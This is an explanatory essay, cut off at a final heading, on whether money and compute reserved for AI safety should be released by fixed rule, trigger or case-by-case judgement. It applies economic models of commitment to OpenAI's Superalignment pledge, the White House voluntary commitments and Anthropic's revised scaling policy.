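# Fixed schedules or case-by-case decisions: releasing compute and money reserved for AI safety

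## What is being reserved for AI safety, and who decides when it is released?

AI safety is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. This work uses money and compute, which means computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) defines compute as the specialised chips, data centres and power that companies need to train AI models and run them for customers.

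AI companies, foundations and governments can set aside money or compute for safety work long before anyone uses it. They might wait because the most dangerous systems may not exist yet, and some donors hope that a later generation of AI will do much of the research itself, so that a dollar will buy more research then than it does now. But they must eventually decide when to release the reserve, and in the meantime other people will want the money or chips for other things. They can fix a rule in advance or trust somebody's judgement when the time comes. No AI developer appears to have used a fully mechanical rule to release such a reserve.

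A *reserve* is compute or money set aside for safety work and not yet used. A *release* makes part of it available for that work. A *schedule* is a rule, fixed in advance, for how much to release and when. The rule can depend on dates, a formula or a *trigger*, which is an observable event or measurement that sets off a release. *Discretion* means that a person or board decides on each release at the time. "Safety work" here means research that makes AI systems less likely to do harm, while *capability research* makes them more powerful. The line between the two is blurry, and some projects do both.

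### Money keeps, compute does not

Compute cannot be saved for later the way money can. A foundation that sets aside a billion dollars for five years still has it at the end, and probably more, because it can invest the money. A cluster of 10,000 chips yields 240,000 chip-hours a day, and any hours not used that day are lost. A company that "reserves" compute for safety can therefore only reserve a claim on future capacity.

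The simplest way to reserve compute for safety is to set aside a share, say 10 percent of the chips the company is running, so that the amount grows with the company. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a developer whose installed compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent for safety amounts to twice as many chips after half a year.

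A claim can also be a contract for future delivery. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has reserved capacity worth $125 billion to $150 billion that it expects to come online between 2028 and 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), summarising a Fortune report. Anthropic bought that capacity for its work in general, but a safety reserve could take the same form. The holder of such a contract may have to pay for the chips even if it is not ready to use them when they arrive. About 80 percent of an earlier, smaller total of $518 billion in Anthropic's planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), citing Reuters.

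Finally, a holder can own a cluster outright. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that, among leading developers, Google and Meta mostly own their chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud companies.

Money can be used to buy compute later, at the price at that time. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that the price of an hour on a GPU, the most common type of AI chip, had risen about 30 percent that year, even though chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. A donor who saves cash to buy compute may therefore get less of it if prices keep rising, and if many buyers rush to get compute at once, there may be little for sale at any price.

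Saving compute for later is harder. A company can lend this year's safety hours to its capability researchers in exchange for a promise of more hours next year, but the safety team then has to rely on the people most eager to keep using the chips to honor that promise.

### Three kinds of holder

Inside a company, the decision is how to divide the chips. Gan writes it as a sum:

x + s + i = 1

where x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share that serves customers. Every point added to s has to come out of x or i. At Anthropic the choice is unusually free. In its registration statement, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that any of it can go to any use, and says that it plans this pool as a whole and not workload by workload.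 Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds that the company does not disclose how it decides the split. As far as an outsider can tell, then, safety researchers at Anthropic get their chips by discretion. OpenAI once promised something closer to a schedule, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years.

Foundations and individual donors hold money, or more often shares. The largest new example is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the fund holds 846,840,960 shares, a little under 5 percent of the company. Anthropic's founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their own shares in time, though these pledges are not binding. Employees have pledged shares too, and the company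 matches those gifts. A reserve held in these shares is awkward because its value rises and falls with the value of a company whose products the safety work is about.

A regulator can order companies to keep a minimum share of compute for safety, called a *compute floor*, without holding any chips or money itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed such a floor. Six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Gan points out that they committed to monitoring, audits and board oversight, but that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

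### How large the reserves are

Before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, a rough estimate put the money potentially available for AI safety philanthropy at almost $100 billion, most of it tied to Anthropic. A more cautious guess was $40 billion. AI safety nonprofits spend about $1 billion a year, so the larger sum would last about a century even if it earned no interest.

The figure has probably grown since. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share price rose from $25.91 in February 2026 to $58.90 in May, and the shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. But these gains don't translate directly into grants for safety researchers, because many holders cannot yet sell freely and some of the pledges may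 never become gifts.

Much of the money is also not reserved for AI safety alone. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* summarises TechCrunch's estimate of what the listing could send to charity: about $80 billion in the Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in company matching. These sums cover charity of every kind, and the fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. However, TechCrunch's interviews suggest that employees' gifts will lean towards AI safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good.

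The best figures for compute come from the same registration statement. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, $2.38 billion of that went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. Serving paying customers accounted for no more than 27 percent of the total. Gan calculates that the share was at most 38 percent the year before.

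Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one sample week in July, according to the company's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. Anthropic called the figure conservative because when compute served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability, according to the Indian Express article *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. But the figure covers a single week and, as Gan notes, rests on best-effort labels.

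If 6 percent held for the whole half-year and applied to the full $5.93 billion, safety research would have used about $360 million of compute in six months. This estimate is crude and probably too high, since the $5.93 billion includes internal uses other than research. Still, it puts one company's safety compute in the same range as the yearly spending of the entire nonprofit field, and the company can change safety's share of its compute whenever it likes.

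### Four ways to govern a release

Take a foundation that holds $10 billion for AI safety and, to keep the arithmetic simple, earns nothing on it.

The foundation could release the money on fixed dates, paying out $1 billion every January for ten years. Anyone could check whether it kept to the plan, and the board would have nothing left to decide. But the foundation would pay out the same amount whether a year had many excellent projects or hardly any. If the critical period for AI arrived just after the third payment, $7 billion would still be unavailable.

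Under a formula, the amount released depends on something the foundation can calculate. A board might release 20 percent of the remaining balance each year. Starting from $10 billion, that gives $2 billion, then $1.6 billion, then $1.28 billion, with about $1.1 billion left after ten releases. Payments shrink if the reserve loses value, so the fund doesn't run out. For example, if the reserve consists of shares and their price halves after the first payment, the second payment falls from $1.6 billion to $800 million. Grantees may then struggle to pay salaries, because the formula doesn't account for their expenses.

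A trigger releases the reserve when a specified event happens. For example, the foundation might hold everything until AI can fully automate software engineering, then spend it all over the following 18 months. That event starts what forecasters call the *takeoff period*, which ends when AI outdoes top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Gan uses 18 months as its length at full speed, and the forecasts he cites have medians between 9 and 18 months. During those 18 months, the foundation would pay out about $555 million a month, more than six times what all AI safety nonprofits together spend now. It would pay nothing until the event happened and people agreed that it had.

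If the board decides case by case, it meets every quarter, reviews the information it has received and votes on how much to release. It might release $50 million in spring and $3 billion in autumn. It can respond to events that no rule-writer foresaw, but people can also talk it into releasing funds or scare it out of doing so.

Real arrangements mix these approaches. Anthropic's board may add up to 2 percentage points to the Public Benefit Fund's stake each time the company's share price rises by 50 percent. Measured from the $83 offering price, the first threshold is $124.50, according to UA.News. The price rise is a trigger that permits an increase, and the board has discretion over whether to make one. This provision covers additions to a reserve, but a foundation could govern releases in the same way. A schedule can also include an *escape clause*, which states in advance when the holder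 may suspend or change the schedule.

The same four methods work for compute. Giving safety research a constant share of the chips is an example of a formula. One of the rules Gan tests is a trigger that gives safety research about 26 percent of the chips until capability passes a set milestone, and 5 percent afterwards.

### Diversion and hoarding

A reserve can fail in two ways. *Diversion* is using it for something other than safety work, and *hoarding* is holding it back when it should be spent on that work.

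The obvious danger for a company is that it will divert reserved compute to other uses. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has, and in the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. Paying customers and capability researchers both want the chip-hours that a safety team holds. A manager can divert them without openly breaking a promise, by relabeling a project that serves both safety and capabilities or by borrowing the chips until after the next product launch.

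Whether a use counts as diversion depends on what the reserve was for. The $200 million for research on workers fits the Public Benefit Fund, whose stated aim is to increase the benefits of AI for humanity. The same grant would be diversion, however worthwhile the research, if it came from a fund that existed only to keep AI systems under control.

Foundations are more prone to hoarding, because a foundation that holds on to its money looks healthy. Its balance grows and it makes no embarrassing grants. Some of the shares that Anthropic's employees give away may go into funds that pay out on the donor's recommendation, so a gift can be formally complete years before any charity receives the money. Here too, whether low spending counts as hoarding depends on what the money is for. A foundation saving for the takeoff period is doing its job if it spends little in 2026, but it is hoarding if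 it still spends little halfway through that period.

With compute, being too cautious about when to use the reserve tends to have the same result as letting others take it. A safety team cannot save unused hours for later, and an AI company short of chips will not leave them idle, so the hours go to customers or to capability research.

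## When does a fixed rule do better than a decision-maker's judgement?

Stanley Fischer (1988) writes that until 1977 discretion appeared to dominate rules, since a central bank with discretion could always adopt whatever policy a rule would have required. By the same reasoning, a board might seem to have no use for a release schedule, since it could choose whatever release the schedule prescribes, or something better when circumstances change.

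### Plans that stop looking best

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed what is wrong with this argument. In one of their examples, a government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once the houses exist, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. People who understand this build there, and the government pays for the dams. If it could bind itself never to protect the houses, nobody would build them. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best plan today stops being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

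The same thing can happen with a compute reserve. Suppose an AI company promises researchers the 5,000 chips that a new safety project will need in its second year, and they turn down other jobs to join. By the second year the researchers have already joined, so if the chips would earn more elsewhere, the company may do best by handing over only 1,000. Researchers who foresee this won't join, and the company will have no project, even though it would rather supply all 5,000 chips than go without one.

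Let r₂ be the release in the second year, a₁ the researchers' decisions in the first, and S the value of the outcome to the company. The best plan sets r₂ so that

(effect of r₂ on S, holding a₁ fixed) + (effect of r₂ on a₁) × (effect of a₁ on S) = 0

The second term is the benefit of attracting researchers in the first year. By the second year a₁ can no longer change, so a company that decides afresh drops the term and releases less. Kydland and Prescott stress that decision-makers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. It doesn't require a conflict of interests either. Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

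People also abandon plans simply because they want something different when the moment comes. In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978), the economist Thomas Schelling describes smokers who behave like two people, one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco. The second can spoil the first one's plan by taking control only occasionally. Similarly, a manager who intends in January to keep chips reserved for the safety team may feel differently three weeks before a product launch, and the team cannot get lost chip-hours back.

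The classic remedy is to restrict one's own choices in advance, as Ulysses does in the *Odyssey* when he has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Ulysses Revisited* (2009) lists the ways people do this: they remove options, make them more expensive, delay them, or avoid learning that they exist. For a compute reserve, the first three could mean a binding contract, a financial penalty and a notice period.

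Turnover can have the same effect as temptation. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, point out that officials who may soon lose office care less about what happens afterwards. In their model, giving the future 60 percent of its proper weight could reflect a 60 percent chance of staying in government. A research director who expects to change jobs next year has a similar reason to favour this year's results.

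### Commitment against flexibility

If temptation were the only problem, the best remedy would be to remove all choice. But decision-makers also learn things that nobody knew when the plan was made. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who must divide money between spending now, c, and saving, k. In advance, the person values the result as

θU(c) + W(k)

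where U and W measure the benefits of spending and saving, and θ is the size of the current need, which averages 1. When the moment comes, the same person values it as

θU(c) + βW(k)

where β is at most 1, and a smaller β means a stronger temptation to spend. Only the person knows θ. If outsiders could verify it, a contract could specify the right amount for every level of need, and there would be no trade-off between commitment and flexibility. This is the theoretical case for triggers, since people need discretion only for the part of the need that outsiders cannot measure.

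When nobody else can observe θ, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Suppose β is 0.8 and θ never exceeds 1.25. A person whose true need is 0.9 will want to spend as much as an untempted person with a need of 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Such a need is possible, so refusing the request would sometimes mean refusing an honest one. But a person with a need of 1.1 will want to spend as if it were 1.375, which is more than anyone ever needs, so refusing that request gives up no useful flexibility. The same is true for any need above 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and the best minimum also constrains people with needs slightly below 1.

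Under a condition that many common distributions of need satisfy, the best rule sets only a floor and leaves people free to choose anything above it. The floor should rise as temptation grows. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) later corrected two of the original paper's results by showing that the best contract can also include "money-burning", a penalty that destroys resources without benefiting anyone.

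In AI, this suggests that a rule should restrict decisions only in the direction they are being pushed. If product teams want the safety researchers' chips, the company needs a minimum share for safety but no maximum. A foundation that tends to hoard money needs a minimum payout, while one that is too eager to spend before the critical period needs a minimum balance.

### A test with numbers

Amador and colleagues find that decision-makers should have less flexibility when their disagreement with the original plan is large relative to how much need varies. A simpler model gives a version of this result that is easy to calculate.

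Suppose the ideal share of a company's compute for safety averages 20 percent but varies from quarter to quarter with variance V. A manager knows the ideal share exactly but, under pressure, releases b percentage points less. Let the loss be the square of the gap between the actual and ideal shares, so missing by 10 points is four times as bad as missing by 5. Martin Weitzman made a similar simplification when he compared regulation by price with regulation by quantity.

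Under discretion, the manager misses the ideal share by b every quarter, so the loss is b². Under a rule that fixes the share at 20 percent, the miss is the distance between the ideal share and its average, so the average loss is the variance of the ideal share, V. The fixed rule therefore does better when b² is greater than V, which is when the pressure b is larger than the standard deviation of the ideal share.

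A trigger or formula can follow some of the movement. If its signal explains a fraction q of the variance V, the loss is only the unexplained part, (1 − q)V.

In this example, the standard deviation is 8 points, so V is 64, and the signal explains half of the variance. The table also includes a floor of the kind Amador and colleagues recommend, set at the level that is best if the ideal share follows a bell curve.

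| Arrangement | Loss when pressure is 10 points | Loss when pressure is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 100 | 25 |
| Fixed share of 20 percent | 64 | 64 |
| Trigger that explains half the variance | 32 | 32 |
| Floor, with discretion above it | about 50 | about 23 |

When pressure is 10 points, the trigger does best and discretion does worst. When pressure is 5 points, discretion does better than both the fixed share and the trigger. The trigger would have to explain more than 61 percent of the variance to do better than discretion.

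The floor does better than discretion in both cases because it can be made strict or loose to suit the pressure. With 10 points of pressure, the best floor is about 17.5 percent of compute, and it binds in roughly five quarters out of six. With 5 points, the best floor is about 10.5 percent, and it binds in fewer than one quarter in three.

The table makes discretion look better than it is, because it assumes managers know the ideal share exactly. If their honest errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, those errors add 16 to the loss. With 5 points of pressure, discretion's total loss is then 41, which is still lower than the fixed share's loss but higher than the trigger's.

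Nobody has published estimates of b or V for an AI company. Anthropic's 6 percent figure covers a single week, so it cannot show how much the share varies or what it should have been. To estimate b, outsiders would need many such figures and an independent judgement of the right share in each period.

### When this quarter's need predicts the next

The test treats every quarter separately, but the need for safety work probably persists. If a company's newest model behaves dangerously in March, it will probably still need attention in June. Halac and Yared show that this persistence creates another kind of time inconsistency, in the rule itself.

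In their model, a government wants to overspend and may claim a need that it doesn't have. The best rule responds to high spending today with limits tomorrow that are too loose for the government's own good. A government whose need is low today expects it to be low tomorrow too, so loose limits would harm it more than they would harm a government with a high need. This discourages false claims. But when tomorrow comes, today's spending can no longer be changed, and the government would rather set sensible limits than the loose ones the rule requires. If needs were independent from one period to the next, the rule chosen at the start would still look best later.

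Few boards would want to let a safety reserve fall into disorder as a punishment, but the result is still a reason not to let a board rewrite its schedule from scratch every January. Managers who expect a fresh start have less reason to worry in November about how next year's rule will treat them.

### When people break the rule

This section has so far assumed that a rule is followed whenever it applies. But governments keep to their own fiscal limits, such as caps on deficits or debt, only about 50 percent of the time, according to International Monetary Fund research cited in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022).

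Suppose a company follows its fixed share with probability p and otherwise lets the manager decide. The expected loss is

pV + (1 − p)b²

and the advantage over pure discretion is p(b² − V). With 10 points of pressure and perfect compliance, the advantage is 100 − 64 = 36. If the company follows the rule half the time, the advantage falls to 18. It shrinks in proportion to p but never quite vanishes, which might suggest that even a weak rule is worth having.

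That conclusion depends on breaches happening at random. Suppose instead that pressure is 5 points in half of all quarters and 15 in the other half, and that the company follows the rule only when pressure is low. In low-pressure quarters, the company loses 64 under the rule, compared with 25 under discretion. In high-pressure quarters, it abandons the rule and loses 225, as it would under discretion. The average loss is about 145, compared with 125 under discretion. A rule that is followed only when pressure is low can therefore be worse than no rule, because it replaces the manager's judgement only in the quarters when that judgement would have done better.

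Fiscal rules seem to fail in a similar way. Governments break them more often after negative budget shocks, when limits are strict, and where legal and political institutions are weak. Some of those breaches may be justified, because a bad shock can raise the need for spending as well as the pressure to spend. In Halac and Yared's model, the best rule is a limit with the maximum available penalty for any breach. If that penalty is weak and very high needs are rare, the best rule lets the government break the limit in those rare cases and accept the penalty. An escape clause, which Susanne Lohmann modelled for central banks, serves a similar purpose.

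Their model also implies that a society with weaker penalties should set looser limits. The same holds in the compute example. Under 10 points of pressure, a floor of 17.5 percent that the company respects half the time, at random, has an expected loss of about 75, compared with about 61 for a looser floor of 12 percent that it always respects.

AI companies that make voluntary promises may face no outside penalty for breaking them. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2017) studies governments in this position, where the penalty for a breach must be one the government would actually carry out. The penalty is then temporary overspending, as Halac and Yared note in the working-paper version of their 2022 article. This can deter a government that fears losing control of its budget, but it would do little to deter a capability team, because overspending would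 give the team more of the safety researchers' chips.

### Is the pressure bias or information?

The test assumes that pressure pushes the manager away from the right answer, but sometimes the people applying the pressure have relevant information. A capability researcher who asks for the safety team's chips may have noticed that the team has no experiments ready to run. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him up or the one who later begs for release. Ulysses could warn his crew about the Sirens in advance, but a board that wrote its schedule in 2026 may know less about the risks of 2028 than the manager who wants to depart from it.

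Even a modest amount of extra information on the managers' side can reverse this result. Suppose managers release 10 points less than the 20 percent that the rule's author thought ideal on average. If all 10 points are bias, the managers' loss is 100, compared with 64 for the fixed share. But suppose 4 of the points reflect something managers have correctly learned, so the ideal averages 16 percent. Then the managers' bias is 6 points and their loss is 36. The fixed share is 4 points too high on average, so its loss rises to 64 + 16 = 80. The trigger is also based on the wrong average, so its loss rises from 32 to 48.

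Two tests can help show whether managers are responding to information or are biased, though neither is conclusive. Managers who are responding to information should sometimes ask for more safety compute than planned. If they only ever ask for less, and mostly just before product launches, bias is the likelier explanation. The second test, based on Amador and colleagues' model, is to look for requests that no plausible need could justify. A manager might have a good reason to cut safety's share to 15 percent, but it is hard to imagine one for cutting it to zero while the company is training a more powerful model.

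### Who writes the rule?

The author of a rule can be biased too. The philosopher Jon Elster once treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, as Ulysses did. He changed his mind partly because his friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, objected that political actors never want to bind themselves, only others. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to his later book on the subject, Elster calls this objection too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. He adds that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

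Ulysses bound himself, but in companies and governments the people who set a rule often bind others. When a board sets a minimum share for safety, it mostly binds research directors and product managers. A regulator binds companies, and a donor's conditions bind a charity's future trustees. The people who set these rules have their own interests. Executives might choose a minimum so low that it never inconveniences them, while a regulator who doesn't pay for the chips might require companies to reserve too many.

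If the rule's author sets the fixed share m points away from the true average, the loss becomes V + m². In the example with 10 points of pressure, an error of 6 points in either direction raises the loss from 64 to 100 and eliminates the rule's advantage. So in this example a fixed share does worse than the manager's judgement if its author has more than 60 percent of the manager's bias. The trigger keeps its advantage until its author is about 8 points off.

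A fixed rule may also just move the dispute over the reserve to when the rule is written. This still reduces the number of chances to divert the reserve to other uses. A board that decides every quarter for ten years makes 40 decisions, and if each carries an independent 5 percent chance of a diversion, the chance of at least one is 87 percent. With a schedule that holds, people who want to divert the reserve get only one attempt. But success would affect ten years of releases, so they will try harder, and if they succeed, the schedule will protect their gains for the whole decade.

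The conditions for writing such rules are often bad. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, finds that countries almost always write constitutions during or after a crisis, when passions and threats make careful drafting hardest. In calm times, people rarely feel enough urgency to agree on one. He recommends that a specially convened assembly write the constitution, because an ordinary legislature would look after its own powers. If the country can wait, the constitution should take effect only some time after it is adopted, to weaken short-term and partisan motives. Kydland and Prescott suggest a two-year delay for new economic rules.

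The equivalent for an AI reserve would be a rule drafted by a group with no claim on the chips or money, with a start date far enough away that nobody knows which product launch it will disrupt. But two years is longer than the whole 18-month takeoff in Gan's model, so a company or foundation that wants this protection would have to adopt its rule well before a crisis makes the need obvious.

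## What became of AI companies' promises of resources for safety?

AI companies have promised resources for safety several times since 2023. In the best-known cases, executives decided each release as they went, and the promises were worded loosely enough to allow it. The record is therefore evidence about discretion and vague wording, not about how a strict schedule would have worked. Five details of a promise matter here: the *base* (the total to which a percentage applies), the dates, an owner with authority to draw on the reserve, a way for outsiders to verify releases, and a penalty for falling short.

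### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made the best-known promise on 5 July 2023. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by its cofounder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It hoped to solve the problem in that time by building an AI system that could do this research about as well as a person, then running it on vast amounts of compute.

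OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, just after Sutskever and Leike left. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune it never received anything close to 20 percent. The team got its compute from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

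Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in a 2026 New Yorker article about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

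These witnesses are not neutral, because many wanted the chips. Most also spoke anonymously. But their accounts agree with one another and with Leike, who wrote under his own name when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

### Twenty percent of what?

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

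The base of the percentage was just as easy to misread. Taken literally, "secured to date" covers only the compute OpenAI had lined up by July 2023. But the South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to mean a fifth of all the compute the company would run until 2027.

The gap between these readings widens as a company grows. The figures below show, only as an illustration, what safety research would have received under each reading in May 2024, ten months after the pledge. They assume that OpenAI's compute doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes in his model, but its real growth may have been different.

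| Reading of the pledge | Share of the company's compute in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| A fifth of everything the company runs | 20 percent |
| 20 percent of July 2023 compute in each year | about 6 percent |
| 5 percent of July 2023 compute in each year | about 1.6 percent |
| 1 or 2 percent of July 2023 compute, with the bulk in year four | about 0.3 to 0.6 percent |

A team with 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute had far less than it was due under the first two readings, roughly what it was due under the third, and more than it was due under the fourth. Over the full four years, even the second reading would come to only about 0.4 percent of all the compute the company used, so OpenAI could keep a promise that sounded like a fifth of its compute while providing very little.

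In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said it was still upholding its commitment to devote at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured "to AI safety over a multi-year period". It said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this defence, because OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the stated purpose was superintelligence alignment, which is narrower than AI safety, and OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If the company now counts that existing work towards the 20 percent, it has changed the promise. The letter gave no breakdown that would show outsiders whether it does. Because the promise covered four years, on the most lenient reading OpenAI cannot miss its target until July 2027.

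### Why the chips didn't arrive

Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". Once the researchers had decided to stay, OpenAI had less to gain from giving them the promised chips, as Kydland and Prescott would have predicted.

Altman has defended changing course in general terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him as saying that some people want a leader who never changes his mind, but that AI is a field "where things change extremely quickly". Kahn's sources describe a long run of refusals to a team that was already far below its promised share. That looks more like bias than like managers learning after July 2023 that 20 percent was too much, though they may have learned that. Murati's answer also suggests that the number was wrong from the start, in which case the fault lies partly with whoever announced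 it.

The team's claim on the reserved compute also depended on Sutskever. According to Kahn's sources, he was the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute. In November 2023, as a board member, he voted to fire Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after this, although another said it had existed from the beginning.

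OpenAI could instead have written something like this: "From 1 October 2023, the head of Superalignment controls 5 percent of the chip-hours we had under contract on 5 July, on chips no older than the company's average." Leike could then have shown a shortfall by the end of December. He would still have had no remedy, because the sentence includes no penalty, and adding one takes legal devices that OpenAI did not use. But the lack of a base and dates in the actual promise did the most damage, because it allowed the company to deny that there was any shortfall.

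### The White House commitments

In the same month as the Superalignment pledge, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what all 16 had done to meet the commitments.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, which made 480 combinations of company and indicator. For each combination, they looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every combination independently, and the whole group settled disagreements.

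The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that joined in September. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

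Only one indicator comes close to a promise of resources. The companies had committed "generally" to "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of their products. To pass, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Google and Inflection passed, while the other 14 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, failed.

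These scores measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. Some high scores are also uninformative. The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images has the highest average score, 92 percent, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. The scores also cannot show whether a company did anything it would not have done without the commitments.

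The disagreements between the two scorers may be the most useful result for anyone designing a reserve. Although both had studied the same commitments and agreed to score them by the same method, they reached opposite answers in 117 of the 480 cases, or 24 percent. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core reason. A company's managers and its safety researchers, who want different answers, would probably disagree more often.

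The commitments named no amount of money or compute for safety research, so they provided no basis for a reserve. They also had no system for verification. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as completion, and that companies report on what they have done, for instance after six months.

Governments have taken little of this advice. The White House Accord of September 2026 again consists of voluntary commitments, as thezvi notes in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, although it includes external review. That same month, Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as OpenAI's employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators that instead base access on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge.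 Outsiders could compare the agreements with the pledge within ten weeks because Altman had specified the level of access.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's promise to pause work reserved no compute or money. It is relevant here because it came closer to a rule with a trigger than anything OpenAI or the White House signatories promised.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that commitment.

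Anthropic's main reason was competition. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. One board member defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

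The argument has some force. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over what happens next. Likewise, a company that gives 20 percent of its chips to safety could fall behind a rival that gives 5 percent, which is one reason to prefer a minimum share that every company must meet.

Anthropic already had competitors when it made its pause commitment in 2023. If it was only willing to pause when they did, it could have written that condition into the policy, and everyone would have known how limited the promise was. Instead, it removed the commitment when rivals' progress made keeping it look like a competitive disadvantage. A pause commitment is only useful if it holds in that situation.

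Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic lists three later versions, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, all from April and May 2026. Frequent revision may well improve a safety policy, but it also shows how easily the company can change its promises.

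Vagueness was a smaller problem for Anthropic's promise than for OpenAI's. Anthropic's had a trigger and a stated consequence, although "adequate" left room for judgement. It had no penalty, and Anthropic could cancel it. Precise wording would have helped Leike prove a breach, but Anthropic's case suggests that it does little to hold a company to a promise the company can lawfully rewrite.

### The OpenAI Foundation's billions

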